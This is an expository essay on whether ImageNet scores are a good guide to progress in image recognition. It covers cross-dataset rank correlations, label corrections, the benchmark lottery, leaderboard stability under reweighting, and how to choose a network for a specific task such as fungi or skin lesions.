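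Their experiment doesn't test that claim directly, because they trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and 9,469 training pictures, and never on the full dataset. Spearman's rho between Imagenette and the other datasets, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.68 on indoor scenes, 0.67 on CIFAR-10, 0.64 on dog breeds, 0.58 on CIFAR-100, 0.56 on MiniPlaces (another set of scenes) and 0.20 on skin lesions. Given what Tuggener and colleagues found about the number of classes, Imagenette is probably a poor substitute for the full dataset, and agreement with full ImageNet scores could be higher or lower.

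With only 11 networks, a single result can also strongly affect the comparison. TinyNet reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10, close to the best, but only 29.6% on the dog breeds, where most of the others scored between 47% and 64%. The low score may be due to a failed training run rather than a flaw in the design. The skin lesion test set has 3,000 pictures, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, and most of the 11 networks scored within three points of one another.

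EfficientNet came first or second on all seven datasets, including the skin lesions, even though a program had found its design using ImageNet scores. Ke and colleagues had suspected that such searches overfit to natural images. The large version of ConvNeXt was among the best networks on both ImageNet and ImageNot, but the version with 2.65 million parameters came last on five of the seven datasets, including Imagenette. A design's rank can thus depend on the network's size and the number of training images, even when the images come from ImageNet.

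## What the results say about steering research by one benchmark

Researchers have long treated a higher ImageNet score as progress in image recognition. That inference needs three premises, and different experiments bear on each:

1. A network with a higher ImageNet score is better at recognising what a picture shows. New images gathered by ImageNet's recipe test whether networks have merely adapted to the old images, and corrected labels test whether they have adapted to the labelling.
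2. A network that is better on ImageNet is also better on other data. Researchers test this by running networks on differently gathered photographs or by retraining them on other datasets.
3. The methods that researchers keep because they raise ImageNet scores are the methods that other tasks need. The evidence comes from training architectures from scratch on other data, and from comparing new architectures with other improvements such as heavier data augmentation.

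The premise about methods is the hardest to test because it also covers methods that researchers abandoned. Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine influential architectures, judging influence by availability in public software libraries, and used the version of each that scored highest on ImageNet. Their experiment shows that the architectures that do best on ImageNet also do best on ImageNot, but not whether a design that did too badly on ImageNet to become popular would have done well on ImageNot. Tuggener and colleagues tested 500 random architectures, which include unpopular designs, and on several datasets with few classes, the best designs were not the ones that did best on ImageNet.

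### How papers use the score in 2026

Volkov and colleagues (2026) call top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set the most widely reported metric in visual recognition. They find that nearly every recent paper on vision architectures reports it, mostly still using the 2012 labels.

ImageNet accuracy now means several things. In AlexNet's day it described a network trained on ImageNet. Many networks now learn from web pictures or unlabelled images, and papers report their ImageNet accuracy with frozen features, as *Xray-Visual Models* does. Stevens calls this the default stand-in for the quality of a network's features. Volkov and colleagues also give ImageNet scores for general-purpose language models that accept images, and Bertran and colleagues used the validation images to test whether AI agents overfit when they try to improve a classifier.

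If a network was trained on other data, its ImageNet accuracy is a transfer result on one task among many. It is also a poor measure of the architecture, because the networks differ in their training data as well as their design. Abnar and colleagues had already advised against judging large pre-training runs by a single task.

### Four recommendations

Salaudeen and Hardt think a good benchmark's main function is to rank models reliably. They argue that accuracies fall sharply after small changes to a dataset, while the order of the architectures stayed the same on a dataset built to be as different as possible from ImageNet. They conclude that worries about ImageNet "may be overstated", and that it may not be special apart from its scale and diversity. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presenting a book by Hardt in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise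 calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their claim to benchmarks as tools for advancing science, not as measures of what a model can do.

The results also suggest that measuring progress may not require clean labels. Volkov and colleagues, however, want benchmark makers to keep correcting the labels, because annotators discover many errors and unclear definitions only while they work. They recommend trained annotators and model suggestions, which their own project used, as well as expert sources such as iNaturalist, a website for identifying wild species, and a lead annotator who connects the labellers with the researchers. They think noisy labels were defensible when models performed much worse than people. But they warn that a cleaner benchmark may create unwarranted confidence, since it still has the old pictures and classes.

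The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Label errors may do little harm when researchers compare architectures trained on the same noisy labels, as on ImageNot, but they can still mislead when the models' training data differ, as with EVA-02 and SigLIP2-g.

Fang and colleagues want researchers to search directly for methods that work on practical datasets not collected from the web, and propose the average score on their own six datasets as a benchmark. Even after they accounted for a network's ImageNet accuracy, its average score on five of the datasets helped to predict its score on the sixth, except when the sixth was the satellite images. They suspect that most methods that help on ImageNet also help on some practical tasks. But they worry that the methods that help on huge web datasets, such as larger models, may hardly overlap with those that help on practical ones, such as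 better augmentation. The gains of the largest CLIP network on the camera-trap images suggest some overlap.

Stevens wants each science to have a benchmark built from its own tasks, so that the pictures come from the right source, the labels are as detailed as the work requires, and the scores measure what scientists want to know. Ecology already had many public datasets, but their formats differed, and each paper compared its results with whichever network was best at the time. Most vision researchers also assumed that ImageNet was enough. Stevens offers BioBench as a template for fields such as medicine and manufacturing. It tests a network on all nine of its tasks within hours on one graphics processor. However, the paper marks only five of the nine tasks as serving a specific ecological application, and one of the other four uses videos from the web.

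### What a wider claim requires

Freiesleben and Zezulka propose four steps for assessing claims that go beyond a benchmark's scores: state the claim exactly, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. The narrower claim then goes through the same steps.

Someone might claim that ConvNeXt-Tiny is better at image classification than ResNet-50 because it scores 6.4 points higher on ImageNet. For that lead to hold on more images like ImageNet's, the test images must be independent of the networks, drawn at random from one source, and numerous enough. With 50,000 images, chance can't explain a 6.4-point lead. Researchers have tuned networks on the validation set, so its images aren't fully independent of the networks, but experiments with ImageNetV2 showed no sign that this favoured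 newer networks.

For a claim about image classification, a lead on ImageNet should also hold on other datasets and under other metrics. The evidence for that is much weaker. In one 2026 comparison on chest X-rays, ConvNeXt-Tiny beat ResNet-50 by less than a point. An even smaller ConvNeXt, trained from scratch, came last among 11 designs on five of seven datasets.

The last set of conditions is that ImageNet's classes and pictures cover what people mean by image classification, and that its metric reflects success at it. A third of the images have several valid labels, so a single label per picture suits them poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that the competition's top-5 rule can also give odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the rule accepts a list of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It rejects a list of two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier,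 a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are plausible for a dog on a street.

We can still conclude that the published ConvNeXt-Tiny matches the label on web photographs of ImageNet's classes more often than the published ResNet-50, and it probably stays ahead on most other web photographs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka make the broader claim that ImageNet's ranking of models carries over to other image classification benchmarks, and they think this justifies using it to track engineering progress. Their case study draws on ImageNetV2, LAIONet, ImageNot and the 2018 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, all of which use web pictures. It leaves out the application datasets and the random architectures, where the ranking often changed. By their own procedure, the claim about rankings also needs to be narrowed to web pictures or to networks that are far apart in accuracy.

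### When the choice of tasks picks the winner

Researchers who use several datasets instead of one must choose which ones to use. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks its field has adopted. They ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first.

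They also ranked 32 vision networks on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which include ordinary photographs, satellite and medical images, and tasks such as counting objects in a scene. Kendall's tau between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking averaged about 0.60, so roughly one pair of networks in five was ordered differently in the two rankings. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

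Datasets on which scores vary most have the most influence on a plain average, whether or not they matter most. In the scores published by Fang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50 by 2.6 points on ImageNet, and each model is ahead on three of the six application datasets. ResNet-50 leads by 1.75 points on average across the six, but most of that comes from the protein images, where it leads by 8.7 points. Without them, its lead is 0.36 points.

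Dehghani and colleagues add that the research community makes the lottery worse. Reviewers ask for results on established benchmarks, so authors choose them to be safe. Over time, researchers also develop tricks specific to a benchmark, and a new kind of method that can't use them looks worse than it is. But Dehghani and colleagues also describe the problems of having no agreed benchmark, as in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Papers in that field use different metrics and data splits, and the ranking of methods can change with the metric. Dehghani and colleagues therefore want to keep shared benchmarks. They recommend guidelines for building and using them, significance tests, limits on tuning, and reviewers who treat a benchmark score as a sanity check instead of demanding a record.

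The choice of benchmarks may mostly affect which model comes first. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a language-model leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Removing one of them hardly changed the ranking (tau = 0.946), and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, although the leader fell to fourth. The leader also changed in 38% of 10,000 random reweightings of the six. The leaderboard therefore seems more reliable for making a shortlist than for supporting a paper whose main claim is a new record. How much the ranking changes also depends on which benchmarks one removes, since the worst choice of four out of the six lowered tau to 0.764.

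Another possible explanation is that rankings disagree because models differ in how well prepared they are for each benchmark. Zhang (2026) reports an average tau of only 0.52 between 24 benchmarks for 61 language models used without further training. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) first fine-tuned every model in the same way on each benchmark, and the rankings then agreed much better. Equal preparation also helped in image classification, where the strong correlation for frozen features in 2018 disappeared when the networks had different training recipes. But unequal preparation doesn't fully explain the disagreement there, because Fang and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks with the same search over settings and still found weak correlations.

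Other researchers try to make the choice of tasks less arbitrary. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a paper on time-series classification, looks for a small set of datasets that preserves the ranking from a larger pool. *Task Priors* proposes evaluating vision models over a probability distribution of tasks instead of a fixed, hand-picked list. Both methods still require someone to choose the pool or the distribution.

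### Choosing a model for one task

Freiesleben and Zezulka separate interpreting a score from acting on it. A score can be a sound measurement and still be a bad basis for a decision. They require that the decision rule reflect the real gains and losses, treat the relevant groups fairly, and cause no harmful side effects. People act on ImageNet scores mainly to choose a network for a task and to decide which research directions deserve more work. The four recommendations do not hold up equally well in both uses.

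Someone who needs to identify fungi has little use for an overall ranking. Among the best networks of the 11 families in BioBench, SigLIP 2 has the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest ecology average. But it ranks first on only one of the nine tasks, recognising animal behaviour in web videos, and it trails BioCLIP 2 by 12.0 points on fungi and by 7.9 on pressed plants. A fungus researcher who chose among these networks by either ImageNet accuracy or the average of Stevens's benchmark would therefore pick SigLIP 2 over a network that is better at the job. Scores on the individual tasks are more useful, which supports Stevens's basic idea but means that benchmarks need to be divided more finely than one per science. The average that Fang and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

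Salaudeen and Hardt's ranking view does not apply here, as the limit they place on its scope implies. A clinic has to know whether any of the networks is accurate enough, which a ranking does not show. If two networks differ by 0.004 in AUC, their order hardly matters and the clinic may as well take the cheaper one. Corrected labels help someone who wants to classify everyday photographs, but they give no information about retinal scans.

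A ranking by overall accuracy cannot account for fairness or for the fact that some errors are worse than others. Missing a melanoma is worse than raising a false alarm, but accuracy counts them equally. On the DollarStreet household photographs, models with higher ImageNet accuracy had a larger accuracy gap between pictures from Europe and Africa, which their ImageNet scores do not reveal. It is safest to shortlist networks by ImageNet accuracy and then test them on one's own images. With 500 test images and accuracies near 85%, each score is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so small differences between networks will remain uncertain.

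### Judging a field's direction

Whether ImageNet pointed research in a good direction depends on many choices over many years, and the ranking view is strongest on this question. The landmark architectures kept their order on ImageNot. Fang and colleagues also credit ImageNet with teaching computer vision researchers early on that large convolutional networks work well when trained on graphics processors. The dispute is about the smaller gains since then.

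Suppose researchers try ten ideas and keep the one that does best on ImageNet, and that each idea's gains on ImageNet and on the target task follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing on the target task gains 1.54 standard deviations there, and choosing on ImageNet gains r × 1.54. With r = 0.96, the 2018 figure for fine-tuning on web-collected datasets, that is 1.48. With r = 0.28, the figure for the 14 stronger networks on the averaged application datasets, it is 0.43. Research guided by ImageNet still helps the target task as long as r is positive, but it may help much less than research guided by the task itself.

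Direct tests have their own cost, because small test sets are noisy. If the ideas' true accuracies on the target task have a standard deviation of one point around 85%, and the test set has 1,000 images, sampling error adds a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The measured and true accuracies then have a correlation of about 0.66, so choosing on the small test set yields two thirds of the possible gain. A large proxy with r = 0.7 would do slightly better. (Networks tested on the same images share part of the sampling error, so the real loss is smaller.)

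This trade-off favours the application benchmarks of Fang and colleagues and of Stevens where the test sets are large and the networks' scores clearly differ. It counts against tasks like BioBench's plankton task, on which nearly all networks score close to chance. If each science had its own benchmark, fewer people might also compare their methods on the same test, a mild form of the problem in recommender systems.

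Further gains on ImageNet's 2012 labels are an increasingly poor measure of a network's skill, and continual relabelling solves that problem. Revised labels make scores from different years incomparable, but the images stay the same, so anyone who has stored a network's predictions can rescore them without running it again. Better labels still can't show, however, whether researchers neglected a method that microscope images needed.

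When a whole field uses one score as its guide, that score also changes what people build. Freiesleben and Zezulka want decision-makers to consider this kind of side effect. For example, label smoothing raises ImageNet scores, and only tests on other datasets revealed that it harms frozen features.
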